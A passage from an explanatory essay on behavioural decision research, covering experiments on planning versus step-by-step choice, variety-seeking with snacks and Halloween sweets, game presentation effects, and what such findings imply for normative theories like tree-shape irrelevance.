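B(1 − e)³e + (1 − B)e³(1 − e).

If e is 10%, this is about 7% for someone who looks ahead and less than 0.1% for someone who doesn't, so such a pattern almost certainly comes from a planner who made one mistake. The researchers also allowed people to switch methods halfway through. Their conference summary reports distinct groups of people who differ in how much they plan and whether they switch.

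In another pair of experiments from the same conference session, Hotaling had people choose between a two-stage gamble and an alternative, which was a sure reward, a simple gamble or a second two-stage gamble. People made the best choice less often as the alternative became more complicated, and more often as they gained practice. These results are what one would expect if part of the tree's effect comes from the effort of reading it. They also fit Johnson and Busemeyer's finding that people depart from their plans more often in longer trees.

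### Snacks, sweets and games

Experiments with goods usually compare choosing several things together with choosing them one at a time. In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, Itamar Simonson (1990) let students choose a snack for each of three class meetings. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with only 9% of those who chose each snack on the day. The students who chose in advance probably overestimated how soon they would tire of their favourite. But those who chose on the day also had more information, because they knew what they felt like eating.

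Daniel Read and George Loewenstein removed most of that difference in *Diversification Bias* (1995) by studying children on Halloween. Children who could take two chocolate bars at one house all took one of each kind. When they took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, only 48% ended up with two different bars. Either way, the bars went into the same bag for later. This comes close to the sweater, the wrench and the snack, except that a child at the first house may not have known what the second would offer.

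Andrew Schotter, Keith Weigelt and Charles Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, found that people often don't treat a game's tree and its table as the same problem, though some theorists think they should. Threats that would hurt the player who carried them out had more influence when participants saw the game as a table. A tree makes it easier to see that the other player would have no reason to carry out the threat.

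Experimenters also test whether people play differently when they respond to a move after seeing it than when they submit a complete plan beforehand. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness (2011), in *The Strategy versus the Direct-Response Method*, surveyed 29 such comparisons. Sixteen found no difference in how people played, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. People tended to punish others less when they had to plan it in advance, which suggests that anger at an actual move accounts for some of the difference.

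### From how people choose to how they should

The experiments show that many people plan to gamble and then take the sure $9, but they don't show which of the two decisions was the mistake, or whether either was. Busemeyer and colleagues raise the same problem with the example of a woman who plans to end her pregnancy if a test finds a birth defect, but no longer wants to when it does. They see no way to know which of her two emotional states should guide her.

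It matters why someone changed course. If the student wrongly predicted how she would feel, she made her later decision with better information. If she overlooked a branch, she will probably correct herself once somebody points it out. If her tastes changed along the way, she is in Ulysses' position, which tree-shape irrelevance was not meant to cover. The experiments on snacks fit the first explanation and those on complicated trees fit the second, while the loss of nerve at Indiana could fit either the first or the third.

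The participants who kept separability give Hammond little support either. Most of the people in Nottingham violated independence when they answered the questionnaire, and apparently ignored past risks when they chose. An agent that does both, and can foresee its own choices, would pay the notary.
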